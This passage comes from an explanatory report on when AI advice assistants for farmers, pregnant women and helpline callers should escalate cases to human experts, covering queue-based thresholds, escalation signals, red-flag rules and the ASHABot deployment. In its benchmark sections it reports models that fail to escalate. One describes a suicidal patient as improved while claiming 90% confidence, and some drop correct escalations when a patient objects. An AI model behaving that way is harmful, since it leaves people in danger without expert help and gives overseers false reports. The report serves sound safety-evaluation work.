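| 15 | 4 | 80% | Those with 30% risk |
| 25 | 6 | 70% | None |

At a backlog of 25, the assistant stops escalating, even when it has a 30% chance of being wrong. That follows from the costs, but it is alarming in a service where some errors could kill someone. The KTH rule also uses only the assistant's confidence, not the question or answer, so it can't detect red flags. A real service would have to check for them before applying the rule.

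Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, reach the same conclusion about backlogs. Their threshold is a level of risk instead of confidence, so it rises when the queue is long, and fewer cases are escalated. They also find that when the AI becomes less reliable, for example because a new pest has arrived that it doesn't know, the best policy is to escalate more cases and accept a longer queue for a while. If the error risks in the officer's district doubled, the value of one more slot would triple, from 1 to 3. Wang and Rachev also prove that beyond a certain limit, no threshold can keep errors down without the queue growing endlessly, and only more experts or a better AI would help.

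### Learning only from escalated cases

The formula uses the assistant's true chance of being right, which a service usually has to learn after launch. The service finds out whether the assistant's answer was correct when an expert reviews the case, but it learns nothing when the assistant answers the user directly, unless someone complains.

A system that estimates its accuracy only from escalated answers can permanently overestimate it. Suppose an assistant gives a certain kind of answer with high confidence but is right only 70% of the time. There is about a one in six chance that the first five answers experts review are all correct. If that happens, the system estimates its accuracy at 100% and stops escalating these answers. Experts never review another one, so the estimate never changes, and about three in ten users who receive this kind of answer get a wrong one.

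Saketos and colleagues designed an algorithm called KL-PBD to avoid this trap. It works as follows.

1. The algorithm sorts answers by confidence level. In the experiments, the language model answered each question 20 times, and its confidence was the share of answers that agreed with the most common one.
2. For each level, it records how many answers experts have reviewed and how many were right.
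3. It calculates a deliberately low estimate of the accuracy at that level, the lowest that is still reasonably compatible with the reviews. Without any reviews, the estimate is zero.
4. It calculates the threshold for the current backlog, using these low estimates to predict how busy the experts will be.
5. It escalates the case if the low estimate is below the threshold. Each finished review then updates the estimate.

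The low estimate is very cautious at first. In a run of 100,000 questions, it is only about 15% after 9 correct answers in 10 reviews, about 68% after 90 in 100, and about 84% after 900 in 1,000. A lucky start therefore can't end the checking, but a reliable assistant will gradually accumulate enough correct reviews to answer alone.

The researchers tested KL-PBD on school maths problems, harder maths problems and medical exam questions, using small open language models from the Qwen family. The penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting case. Only eight cases could wait at a time, and the expert finished a case in 35% of rounds. With these penalties, the basic rule would set the threshold at 75%, while the best policy that accounts for waiting never sets it above about 69%.

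The table gives each method's extra loss compared with a policy given the model's true accuracy from the start. One unit is the loss from one wrong answer. The figures are averages over 100 runs of 100,000 questions with the model Qwen3-4B.

| Method | Medical exam questions | Harder maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| KL-PBD+, a less cautious variant | 40 | 108 |
| KL-PBD | 100 | 424 |
| Same rule, but using the average of past reviews | 2,237 | 1,057 |
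| Same rule, but trusting the model's stated confidence | 2,579 | 232 |
| Cautious learning that ignores the queue | 7,611 | 7,647 |

Ignoring the queue did the most harm in both columns, though it did none when the expert could clear every case before the next question arrived. Trusting the stated confidence worked well on maths, where it helped predict whether an answer was right, and badly on medicine, where it was a poor guide. When all 20 of the model's answers to a medical question agreed, they were still wrong 21% of the time. So the standard version of KL-PBD isn't always the best choice, but it avoids the worst failures when nobody knows whether the confidence scores are reliable.

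The results for the method that used the average of past reviews show the trap. In every setup, the runs that escalated less had higher costs. In one setup, the extra cost ranged from 11 to 10,658 across runs, so a team that tested such a system only once might well see a good result and launch it.

Several of the model's assumptions don't hold in the services described so far. It assumes that experts are always right, yet the CataractBot doctors disagreed about how long patients should wait before washing their hair. It also treats all errors as equally serious, whether the advice gets a seed variety wrong or a dose. A service could run the algorithm separately for each type of question, with its own error penalty, but each type would need its own reviews. The model also assumes that the assistant's accuracy stays constant, that hard cases take no longer to review than easy ones, and that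 each round of waiting does the same harm to everyone. The last assumption fails for a farmer who sprays at dusk, because an answer that arrives later is too late to use. The experiments used exam questions and simulated experts, so nobody has yet shown that the algorithm works with real officers or doctors.

A simpler protection is to have experts check a few of the answers the assistant didn't escalate. If the officer used one of the 20 daily slots to check a randomly chosen answer, they would find an error about once every three weeks, but would miss about one error every four days because they reviewed one fewer escalated case each day. Checking only answers with an estimated 10% risk would be more informative. Finding an error about every ten days would support the estimate, while finding one every three days would mean the true risk was closer to 30%.

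Lykouris and Weng warn that setting aside a fixed share of reviewers' time for such checks can waste it, because the numbers of posts and reviewers keep changing. Their algorithm instead picks the cases whose labels would be most informative, moves them to the front of the queue, and allows only one of them in the queue at a time. That makes sense on a platform with billions of posts, but a small advice service may prefer a fixed number of random checks, which are easy to explain and don't depend on the system's own estimate of which labels it needs.

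### Several experts with different limits

A service with several experts has to decide whether to escalate each case and which expert should get it. Sending every case to the best expert would overload that person, and sending each case to the best expert who is still free can also go wrong. Suppose two officers, Ama and Kofi, can take one case each. Ama could prevent 6 units of harm in the first case and 5 in the second, while Kofi could prevent 5 in the first and only 1 in the second. Ama is better at both, but if she takes the first case and Kofi takes the second, they prevent 7 units in total. If Kofi takes the first and Ama waits for the second, they prevent 10.

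Wu and colleagues show that the best assignment gives each expert a separate shadow price, which is higher for experts in greater demand. Each case goes to whoever has the highest expected accuracy minus that price. Their algorithm raises an expert's price whenever that expert gets more than the intended share of cases, and lowers it again afterwards. They assume that the correct answer becomes known no matter who handled the case, so their method doesn't face the problem that KL-PBD was built to avoid.

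*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes DeCCaF, a system for teams that review possible fraud. One model estimates whether the AI would be right about a case, and another estimates this for each expert. A solver then assigns cases in batches to keep the total cost of errors low without exceeding anyone's workload limit. Training requires only one expert's opinion on each past case, which is all that most services have. The limits can change from day to day without retraining, such as when an expert is absent. In tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, DeCCaF cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with other methods. Real experts may be less predictable, and poor estimates of their skills could erase a gain of that size.

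Alves and colleagues also advise against training the AI and the escalation rule together. Joint training lets the AI remain weak on the cases it would normally escalate, and it has to handle those cases itself when the experts are away. An assistant that is weakest on the hardest questions would be dangerous for a service whose only officer is often in the field.

Experts' availability and accuracy change over time. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) allows for experts who come and go or become tired. Its algorithm keeps learning by occasionally choosing an action at random, which may mean giving a low-confidence answer. That is acceptable in an experiment, but in medicine or crisis support the random choices should only send extra cases to a person.

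Experts with similar skills should share one queue. If two officers can each handle 20 cases a day and each receive 16 in a separate queue, the average time to a reply is 0.25 days. If they share one queue of 32 cases a day, it falls to about 0.14 days, because neither officer sits idle while cases wait for the other. To share a queue, the officers need to speak the same languages and know the same crops.

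### What human gatekeepers teach

*Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services* (Shumsky and Pinker, 2003) analyses a gatekeeper who, like the assistant, diagnoses each customer's problem and then either tries to solve it or refers the customer to a specialist. The gatekeeper's chance of success falls as problems become more complex. The best policy is to treat problems up to a certain complexity and refer the rest, with the cut-off depending on the costs of treatment by the gatekeeper and by the specialist. This is the basic rule with complexity in place of confidence.

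Shumsky and Pinker also studied how to pay gatekeepers whose employer can't see how hard each case was. Bonuses based only on the referral rate don't always lead to the best decisions, and the employer may also need to reward the number of customers served. The same problem can arise when a health service buys an assistant from a company. If the contract pays for every case kept away from a doctor, the company profits from a lower threshold, while patients suffer the consequences of the errors. Payment should also depend on missed escalations, which the service can only count if it checks some of the cases the assistant kept.

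Human gatekeepers change their behaviour under pressure. *Gatekeepers at Work* (Freeman, Savva and Scholtes, 2016) analysed 16,355 births at a British maternity hospital, where midwives decide when to call in a doctor. In very busy periods (1.90 patients per midwife), women whose labour had been induced were 14.2% more likely to have a doctor-led delivery than in very quiet periods (0.39 patients per midwife). Women whose labour had started naturally were 28.8% less likely to get an epidural in the busy periods.

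The midwives passed on more cases when they themselves were busy, whereas the KTH rule passes on fewer when the experts are busy. An assistant can talk to thousands of people at once, so its own workload gives it no reason to escalate. But a service such as a helpline may have nurses between the assistant and the doctors. On a busy day, those nurses, like the midwives, would pass more cases to the doctors when the doctors had the least time for them.

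Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, model a company that can use a chatbot, human agents or both before customers reach an expert. They find that adding a chatbot doesn't necessarily mean the company should employ fewer human agents. It can be best for those agents to spend more time on each customer instead. The model maximises profit, so it doesn't carry over directly to a clinic, but a health service could consider using the time its assistant saves to raise the threshold and let nurses see more people.

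### Is a moving threshold fair?

Suppose two farmers send the same question about the same caterpillar, and the assistant has a 30% risk of error for both. The farmer who asks on Monday, when two cases are waiting, gets an officer, while the one who asks on Thursday, when 30 are waiting, gets only the assistant. The second farmer needs an officer just as much and did nothing to cause the different treatment.

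The difference may also follow a pattern. Backlogs grow after heavy rain or during an outbreak, so farmers in the worst-hit area would be the least likely to reach an officer. If only one officer speaks a minority language, that officer's queue may be long all year, which would keep the threshold lower for speakers of that language.

There is some evidence of this harm in hospitals. Freeman and colleagues cite two studies of intensive care. In one, emergency patients were less likely to get a bed when the unit was fuller, and in the other, a full unit was more likely to discharge patients early. Freeman and colleagues conclude that patients affected by such decisions were more likely to need a costly readmission. Doctors made these decisions without a formula, so experts already change their threshold when they are busy, even where nobody has written one down.

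A fixed threshold wouldn't treat the two farmers equally either. Both could join the queue, but the second would be at the end of a queue of 30 and, at 20 cases a day, would wait a day and a half for an answer. By then the caterpillars might have eaten much of the crop. A fixed threshold also makes everyone who comes later wait longer, including people with more urgent problems. A moving threshold is therefore easier to defend than it first appears, provided that it never applies to the most dangerous cases.

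Fixed red flags provide that protection. Callers should reach a human expert, whatever the backlog, if a child has drunk pesticide, a baby has stopped moving in the womb, or they have a plan for suicide. The threshold then moves only for the remaining cases, where an error does less harm. The service must also keep an expert free for red-flag cases, because escalation does not protect a caller who then joins a queue of 30.

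The officer can reserve some slots for red flags. If two red flags arrive on an average day and the officer reserves four of the 20 slots, those four will be enough on about 95% of days. About two of them will go unused on a typical day. Using those two for questions with a 30% risk of error would prevent 0.6 errors, so the officer should release unused slots to ordinary cases late in the day. Health systems already reserve slots. In a review of ways to improve referrals, SUPPORT Summaries (2016) lists dedicated specialist appointments for each primary care practice.

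Reviewing red-flag cases first wastes less time. An officer who reviews 20 cases in an eight-hour day spends an average of 24 minutes on each, so a red-flag case would usually wait no more than 24 minutes for the officer to finish the current one. This works only while the officer is on duty, and even 24 minutes is too long for a poisoned child. The assistant should refer the family to emergency care at once and tell the officer afterwards.

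Reserved capacity doesn't solve the problem for the farmer with the caterpillars, who has no red flag and still gets less help on Thursday than on Monday. A service can limit the difference by setting a minimum for the threshold, and by abstaining when the queue is too long to escalate and the risk is too high to answer. It should also record the threshold applied to each case. Comparing users with the same risk would then show whether people in one district, or speakers of one language, are regularly less likely to reach an expert. If they are, hiring another officer who can take their cases will help them more than changing the formula.

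## Choosing the signals that trigger an escalation

An assistant can use several signals to estimate its risk of error and to notice red flags. Each one misses cases that another catches, so a service needs to combine them.

### Red-flag lists

The simplest red-flag list is a set of phrases, such as "chest pain" or "drank pesticide", that software looks for in every message. It works the same way each time, and a nurse can read and correct it. But it misses danger when people describe it in words that aren't on the list.

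For TRACE, Noora Health's clinicians matched 745 phrasings to 184 symptoms. The romanised Hindi "bachcha move nahi kar raha", for example, counts as reduced movement of the baby in the womb. They then wrote 231 rules, of which 141 need only one symptom and 90 also need a second symptom or a fact about the patient. Burning urination during pregnancy counts as an emergency only if the patient also has a fever, and reduced movement counts as one only from the second trimester.

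*Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* compares TRACE with the earlier system, which gave a language model a plain list of danger signs. On 427 real messages, including 147 emergencies, TRACE reduced missed emergencies from about 64 to 28 but increased false alarms from about 44 to 73. Putting the same rules into the language model's prompt caught just as many emergencies, so the gain came from the rules. The advantage of separating the steps is that staff can see what went wrong. For example, TRACE missed a pregnant woman with a blood pressure of 167 because the rule covered only women already enrolled as high-risk, and a clinician can widen that rule in minutes.

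A model can also spot a red flag and still handle it badly. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes a patient with heart disease who reported chest tightness and asked whether it was anxiety. The model discussed anxiety and advised emergency care if "new or severe chest pain" occurred. Clinicians judged this a mistake because the patient's symptoms already called for urgent advice. A red flag should therefore trigger a handoff, rather than just add a warning to an ordinary answer.

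### Stated confidence

The easiest signal to obtain is the model's stated confidence, but escalating only low-confidence answers misses the errors that the model states with high confidence. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) tested several ways to improve stated confidence on questions about medical images. On the hardest set, which required several steps of clinical reasoning, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

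*Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that larger models don't consistently escalate more or less readily than smaller ones. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) studied small models that hand work to larger ones and proved that poor calibration limits how well any escalation rule can perform. Improving calibration therefore helps more than refining the rule.

### Agreement among repeated answers

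The KL-PBD experiments measured confidence by how many repeated answers agreed. A common alternative is semantic entropy, which *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) calculates by grouping answers that mean the same thing:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of answers in each group. If ten answers split into groups of seven, two and one, H is 0.80. If all ten agree, H is 0, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30.

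Disagreement among a model's repeated answers is good at exposing guesses, since a model that makes up a pesticide dose will probably make up a different one next time. It doesn't expose errors the model has learned, because the model repeats them. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites a study by Tan and colleagues that measured how often semantic entropy ranks a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one. It did so 88% of the time when the model's wrong answers varied, but only 46% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss, when the model made the same error every time.

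In medicine, agreement among AI answers can be a bad sign. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that, in all six models it tested, more consistent answers tended to come with less faithful reasoning. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) calls the underlying problem "reliable incorrectness". Comparing two different models doesn't fully solve it. One pair gave the same answer 94% of the time but shared only 9% of the clinical concepts they cited.

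A service can still test a unanimous answer. The method in *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) checks whether eight matching answers rest on the same reasons, then searches for evidence against them and asks the model again. Since this takes another search and eight more answers, a service might keep it for questions where an error could cause serious harm.

Token probability, the probability the model gave to each piece of text it wrote, can supplement a comparison of repeated answers and takes less compute. It can sometimes reveal uncertainty even if all the answers agree.

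### No match in the approved knowledge base

An assistant that answers from approved documents can escalate when its search finds nothing suitable. This signal suits questions outside a service's material, such as one about a crop that Farmer.Chat's library didn't cover. *KumbhDoot* (2026), a design for assistants at mass gatherings, uses a similar signal, but a weak search result there brings in a language model instead of a person.

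Search scores measure how closely a passage resembles the question, and a passage can be on the right topic without containing the answer. *MATRI* (Jha, Jain et al., 2026), a study of a maternal health chatbot for India, tested its search on 100 questions that each needed several passages. For 74 questions, the top five results included at least one passage that helped answer the question, but on average the top five contained only 29% of such passages. The missing ones might include the advice on when to go to hospital. The assistant should therefore check whether the passages it found answer the question, and escalate if they don't.

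### Missing or conflicting facts

For common questions, experts can list the facts that an answer depends on. For example, working out a pesticide dose requires knowing the product, the crop and the size of the sprayer. Software can then check which facts the user has given and whether they contradict the record, for instance if a pregnant woman's profile says she is in her first trimester but she says she is due next week.

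This catches answers that would be correct for a different patient or field. It fails if the list leaves out an important fact or the stored information is out of date. For example, TRACE's rules can give the wrong result when a woman's profile has the wrong stage of pregnancy, and the system doesn't ask her to confirm it.

### Repeated questions and requests for a person

Software can check whether a user has asked the same question before. A repeated question suggests that the user didn't understand the answer, couldn't use it or didn't believe it, and checking the answer alone wouldn't reveal any of these problems. But some repeats need a fix other than escalation. CataractBot's patients, for example, kept asking when to arrive, which called for access to the hospital's schedule.

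A message that nearly repeats an earlier one may also contain new information. "The baby still isn't moving" closely resembles yesterday's message but is more worrying, so the assistant should check a message for red flags before treating it as a repeat.

A request for a person is the easiest signal to detect, particularly if the service provides a button. People can ask for reasons that software can't identify, such as embarrassment or distrust of machines. But this signal misses people who don't know they are in danger, and the service still has to rank the requests against other cases.

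### A benchmark of 400 healthcare episodes

Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested several of these signals together in *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*. They wrote 40 short scenarios across four kinds of work: updating notes, finding evidence, answering patients' messages and handling calls to a nurse line. Each scenario came in two wordings and five versions, for a total of 400 synthetic episodes. Of the five versions, one was clean, one left out an important fact, one added an outdated summary, one introduced a contradiction, and one revealed a danger sign only after the request.

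Five open-weight models, with 1.7 to 9.7 billion parameters, had to choose whether to answer, ask for clarification, abstain or escalate. The study set aside 80 episodes for tuning and tested the models on the other 320, 100 of which required escalation. A correct decision on whether to escalate earned one point, an unnecessary escalation lost one, and a missed escalation lost five.

The table shows results for models prompted to check for uncertainty and told that missed escalations were worse than unnecessary ones. The controller in the last two columns is a set of rules that could override the model.

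| Model | Accuracy, clean cases | Accuracy, conflicting facts | Missed escalations (of 100) | Missed with controller | Unnecessary with controller (of 220) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 91% | 0% | 97 | 16 | 34 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70% | 41% | 90 | 16 | 34 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 53% | 84% | 48 | 12 | 37 |
| Qwen3-4B | 91% | 12% | 46 | 16 | 38 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97% | 78% | 32 | 24 | 16 |

Accuracy on clean cases was a poor guide to safety. The smallest model got 91% of them right but missed almost every escalation. After a patient disclosed active suicidal thoughts, it wrote a note describing the patient as improved and reported 90% confidence.

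The models' stated confidence could not be used to control escalation. It averaged between 83% and 95% and barely differed between right and wrong decisions. Zheng and colleagues tuned a rule that used confidence alone, and it changed none of the models' decisions. The warning in the prompt was also unreliable. It reduced the largest model's misses from 48 to 32 but raised Gemma's from 36 to 48.

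### The controller and its word patterns

The controller calculates a risk score for each episode:

R = w₁(1 − confidence) + w₂C + w₃M + w₄H

C, M and H equal 1 if the software finds wording that suggests a conflict, a missing fact or a high-risk symptom, respectively, and 0 otherwise. The weights (w₁ to w₄) came from the tuning episodes. A high score forces an escalation, and a medium score replaces an answer with a request for clarification.

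For the largest model, the controller prevented 8 misses and added 12 unnecessary escalations. That trade is worthwhile if a miss is more than 1.5 times as harmful as an unnecessary escalation, so it is a good one at five times and a bad one if the two are equally harmful. If a miss were 20 times as harmful, sending all 320 episodes to a person would do better than using this model with its controller, provided there were enough people. Leaving confidence out of the score made no difference for four models and improved the result for the largest.

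The detectors' main weakness was their reliance on word patterns. Zheng and colleagues wrote 30 phrases that triggered the detectors, then reworded each one, such as by replacing "shortness of breath" with "dyspnea". Recall, the share of phrases the detectors caught, fell from 1.00 to 0.00. They chose rewordings that avoided the patterns, so recall on real messages should be above zero. A method that compared meanings recognised 90% of the reworded high-risk symptoms but only 30% of the missing facts. That test included no harmless phrases, so it didn't measure false alarms.

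The patterns also fired when they shouldn't have. They flagged "no blisters", and one found a numb arm inside "pharmacy, lot number".

One author wrote all the correct answers, and no clinician checked them. In 20 of the 100 episodes that required escalation, another action was also labeled acceptable. When the researchers dropped every episode with more than one acceptable action, the controller's benefit for the largest model disappeared. The benchmark shows that a model can do well on clean cases and still fail to escalate, but its percentages don't predict how often that would happen in a clinic.

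### Results for larger models

Frontier models do better, though they don't make separate signals unnecessary. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gave 11 models what a patient had said so far and classified the advice in each reply. With a short instruction to be safe and action-oriented, GPT-5.5 failed to recommend urgent care in 9.8% of urgent cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 13.7%. But GPT-5.5 also recommended professional care in 56.9% of cases where it should have asked a question or suggested care at home, and advice like that would fill an expert's queue. GPT-5.5 helped write the cases and classified the replies, although two human reviewers agreed with 85% and 95% of its classifications in a sample.

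*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, tested ten models in whole conversations with simulated patients. Even weak models reliably escalated obvious emergencies, but models missed urgency hidden behind routine requests, for example by refilling a prescription without asking how the patient felt. As a result, the share of conversations with adequate triage ranged from 32% for the weakest models to 88% for Claude Opus 4.8. The weakest models also sometimes dropped a correct escalation after the patient objected. A patient's objections can't change the result of red-flag rules that run outside the conversation.

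### Ask another question or escalate?

In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, models often responded with a question when they should have escalated. These questions accounted for 29 of the largest model's 32 misses and 44 of Gemma's 48. The models had often identified the danger. For example, Gemma's output named the symptoms of an overactive thyroid and then requested clarification.

Asking a question can seem like a safe compromise because it acknowledges a problem without committing to anything. Telling a model to look for missing information may make it ask even more often when it should escalate, because almost every case lacks some information. Gemma's shift from escalating to asking under the cautious prompt fits this explanation.

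Larger models tend to have the opposite problem. When the right step in CARE-Bench was to ask, models asked in only 33.5% of replies with the short instruction and 19.0% without it. They most often recommended a non-urgent appointment instead. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports similar behaviour outside medicine, where models could recognise an ambiguous question but usually answered it anyway.

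The assistant should ask a question before escalating only if a plausible reply would change what it does next. In one of Zheng and colleagues' scenarios, a patient requests a refill of thyroid medicine. If the dose is missing, the assistant should ask for it, because the reply may be enough to resolve the request. If the patient also reports palpitations, tremor and weight loss, the assistant should escalate, because those symptoms would be unsafe to ignore at any dose.

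Asking a follow-up question before escalating also requires that the user can answer in time. Suppose one user in ten never replies. If 100 people report a red flag, asking first would leave ten of them without an escalation. If 100 people write only that they feel dizzy and three have an emergency, asking first would miss an average of 0.3 emergencies and could spare the experts up to 97 cases.

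A real assistant can escalate first and collect the missing details while the user waits, so a benchmark that allows only one action exaggerates the conflict between escalating and asking questions.

### When the transcript or translation is wrong

All these signals depend on the assistant having the user's actual words. *Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain* (Singh, Pedapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes transcription errors in voice questions sent to Farmer.Chat. In Hindi, the word for medicine or pesticide (*davā*) was transcribed as "claim" (*dāvā*) 335 times, and "seed" often became "in-between". A language model judged that the farmer's point was lost in 6% of quiet recordings and 10% of noisy ones.

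*Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (Chandrashekar M S, Singh and Pedapudi, 2026) reports word error rates of 16.2% in Hindi, 33.2% in Telugu and 35.1% in Odia for the best system in each language. Across all systems, about a third of errors affected important farming terms.

Such errors can cause unnecessary escalations and prevent necessary ones. A garbled product name has no match in the knowledge base, so the assistant escalates needlessly, while losing the word "pesticide" can cause the red-flag check to miss a poisoning. The model's confidence and the agreement among its answers offer little protection, because it can give the same sensible answer ten times to a question the farmer never asked. Singh and colleagues have designed, but not tested, a step that would flag doubtful crops, chemicals and doses so the assistant could ask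 the farmer to confirm them.

Text has a similar problem. Many Indians type their languages in Roman letters, and 83% of the Hindi messages studied in *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) were written this way. On average, four leading models of the time labelled 25.2% of non-emergencies in Roman letters as having too little information, compared with 12.8% in native script. An assistant with this weakness would ask many people for details they had already given.

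Converting every message to native script first can cause a service to miss more emergencies. When prompted to do this and then reason step by step, GPT-4o recognised 51.7% of the emergencies written in Roman letters, down from 64.3%. Using that prompt only for messages that GPT-4o had first labelled unclear raised the figure to 69.3%. A service should therefore check each original message first and convert only those it can't interpret.

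### A layered rule

Jha and colleagues show the value of checking for danger signs twice, before their chatbot drafts a reply and again afterwards. Of 450 test queries, 270 needed care. The chatbot escalated 239 of these and 24 of the others. The check after drafting triggered 160 of those 263 escalations.

The rule below arranges the signals into ordered steps, and the assistant follows the first step that applies. Nobody has tested this exact combination, so a service should try it on its own past cases before launch.

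1. Check every message for red flags, in the original wording and in any translation. If there is one, refer the user to emergency help or escalate at once, and ask questions afterwards.
2. If the user asks for a person, or asks the same question a third time, escalate.
3. If a word that decides the answer may be wrong, such as a product or a symptom, read it back to the user.
4. If an important fact is missing or contradictory and the user can settle it, ask. If the missing fact could be a red flag, give an emergency contact with the question. Escalate if the user doesn't know or doesn't reply.
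5. If the approved material doesn't contain the answer, escalate.
6. Draft an answer and check it for red flags. Estimate the risk of error from experts' past reviews of similar answers, with agreement among several drafts as one input, and escalate if the chance of being right is below the threshold.

When the queue is too long for steps 2 to 6, the assistant should abstain and give interim advice. The rule doesn't include the assistant's stated confidence. A service should add it only if its own reviewed cases show that stated confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

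Suppose a pregnant woman writes in romanised Hindi that her baby isn't moving, and her profile has no due date. Step 1 sends her to hospital immediately, without first asking how many weeks pregnant she is. If she is in the first trimester, when this symptom isn't an emergency, the trip will be unnecessary, but later in pregnancy a delay could lead to the baby's death.

Someone else writes to a support service, "I can't do this any more." The message could be about an exam or about suicide, so step 4 applies. The assistant asks directly whether the person is thinking about suicide and shows the helpline number in the same message. If the person says yes or stops replying, the assistant passes the case to a counsellor.

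The maize farmer asks about a pesticide dose by voice, with a pump running nearby. The transcript contains a product name the assistant doesn't recognise, so under step 3 it reads the name back and the farmer corrects it. Under step 4, the assistant asks for the sprayer's size. The national register lists the product, but only for cotton. A simple search would count that as a match, but the entry gives no dose for maize, so under step 5 the assistant sends the question to the officer. The officer won't see it until morning, so the assistant tells the farmer not to spray that product tonight.

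## Passing on the case and advising the user until an expert answers

Once the farmer's question reaches the officer's phone, the outcome still depends on whether the officer answers in time and what the farmer does until then. This stage can go badly. ASHABot, the assistant for community health workers in India, escalated the questions its documents couldn't answer, as designed, but hardly any received a reply.

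### ASHABot's unanswered questions

ASHAs (accredited social health activists) are village women in India who visit households, mostly about pregnancy and young children. The government pays them by the task, and they start with three or four weeks of training. Their supervisors, auxiliary nurse-midwives, have 18 months of training, and each looks after ASHAs in several villages. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024) describes a 107-day deployment with 20 ASHAs and 15 nurse-midwives in the Salumbar district of Rajasthan.

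ASHAs write or speak to ASHABot on WhatsApp in Hindi, and GPT-4 answers from documents that doctors have chosen. If the documents don't contain the answer, ASHABot tells the ASHA that it can't answer and prompts the nurse-midwives. Those who tap "Yes" receive the question. The software combines their replies into one answer only if at least three agree.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Clinical questions ASHABot couldn't answer | 264 |
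| Prompts to nurse-midwives | 6,915 |
| Prompts they accepted | 1,491 |
| Messages they sent in reply | 788 |
| Questions that reached a consensus | 19 |

A nurse-midwife took 31 hours on average to reply, and a consensus answer took an average of 59 hours to reach the ASHA. Both standard deviations are far larger than the averages, so a few very late replies probably pulled the averages up. Even so, the system did little better than the supervisor meetings it was meant to improve on. Those meetings usually happen once a week, so an ASHA who saved a question for the next one would wait three and a half days on average. The 19 consensus answers came about a day sooner on average, but the other 245 questions never received a consensus answer.

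Meanwhile, the ASHAs looked for answers elsewhere. One had accidentally given infants too much iron syrup, and when ASHABot couldn't help, she asked a community health officer, who told her an extra drop or two would do no harm. Another asked three times which hospitals offered free treatment under a government scheme, then sent people to the two she already knew. The ASHAs had usually found their own answer by the time a consensus answer arrived, and they often ignored the later one.

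### Why the nurse-midwives didn't reply

Each of the 264 questions produced about 26 prompts, which came to more than four a day for every nurse-midwife. Nobody paid the nurse-midwives to respond or gave them time for it. Some found the questions too basic and wondered why experienced ASHAs were asking them. None of them replied after 5 pm. Three of the 15 sent no messages, and one sent 244 of the 788.

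Others stayed silent because they didn't know the answer. One nurse-midwife told Ramjee and colleagues that if she replied "I don't know", everyone would find out and judge her, so she and most of her coworkers ignored such questions. The software therefore couldn't distinguish a nurse-midwife who didn't know the answer from one who was busy.

Many questions also arrived without the facts needed to answer them. An ASHA would ask about the dose of a medicine without saying whether the patient was the mother or the newborn. Another asked how long a pregnant woman could safely walk, which depends on whether the pregnancy is high-risk. The nurse-midwives couldn't ask for these details because ASHABot had no way to send questions back to the ASHAs. One nurse-midwife didn't answer the walking question because a wrong answer could have put the woman at risk.

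Users spoke 38% of the forwarded questions, and speech recognition added errors of its own to some of these. It turned BCG, the tuberculosis vaccine, into "BCC", and a nurse-midwife skipped the question because she thought it was about a vaccine she had never heard of. When "weight" became "devotional song", nurse-midwives who played the original recording understood the question and answered it correctly. But nurse-midwives were reluctant to play recordings in public.

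Better pay would have fixed only some of this. Jacaranda started by hiring nurses to answer mothers' questions one by one for PROMPTS in Kenya, according to NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026). A paid nurse has a reason to open the message, but she still can't choose a dose without knowing who the patient is.

### What changed in later versions

ASHABot has since grown to more than 11,000 ASHAs in five districts of Rajasthan and Maharashtra, with more than 50,000 questions answered, according to Ho and Jain's *Lessons from deploying HealthBots with experts-in-the-loop*. The experts are still a pool of nurse-midwives. Microsoft's *How ASHABot empowers rural India's frontline health workers*, written when 869 ASHAs had joined, describes the same process and says that the nurses' combined answer comes back "within hours". That could be true of the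 faster cases, but it's hard to reconcile with a mean of 59 hours.

Neither account mentions pay for the nurse-midwives, a way for them to ask clarifying questions, or the share of forwarded questions that now get an answer. Ramjee and colleagues had recommended a daily limit on requests to each expert, a chance for the ASHA to rephrase an unclear question before it goes out, and further work on how to motivate experts. Rephrasing could help a lot, since translation and transcription errors caused most of the "I don't know" replies in their pilot.

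The totals also don't show how many people use the service regularly. Fifty thousand questions from 11,000 ASHAs averages fewer than five each. For *We Are Tired of Explaining*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ASHAs in southern Rajasthan. Nineteen had heard of the chatbot, but none had used it in the past month. They talked about their workload, and one said she couldn't afford to use WhatsApp for this work. Twenty people in one district can't represent 11,000, and several seemed to confuse ASHABot with other apps, but faster replies won't help any ASHAs who have stopped using the service.

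### Is it worth waiting for three experts to agree?

ASHABot's designers wanted several opinions because nurse-midwives have limited training, and they do make mistakes. In one case, ASHABot correctly advised taking iron tablets in the morning on an empty stomach. The ASHA doubted this and asked her nurse-midwife, who wrongly told her to keep taking them at night after food.

Suppose each nurse-midwife is right 85% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that each question has one right and one wrong answer. The 85% is an assumption, since nobody measured it. The chance that a majority of three is right is

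0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 ≈ 0.94

Two more opinions raise accuracy from 85% to 94%, but that gain has to be weighed against the questions that went unanswered while the system waited for agreement.

ASHABot's questions received an average of 2.28 replies, with a standard deviation of 1.76. If that average covers all 264 questions, at least 165 of them must have received a reply, because the same number of replies concentrated on fewer questions would have produced a larger standard deviation. The table compares what ASHABot did with passing on the first reply to each of those 165 questions.

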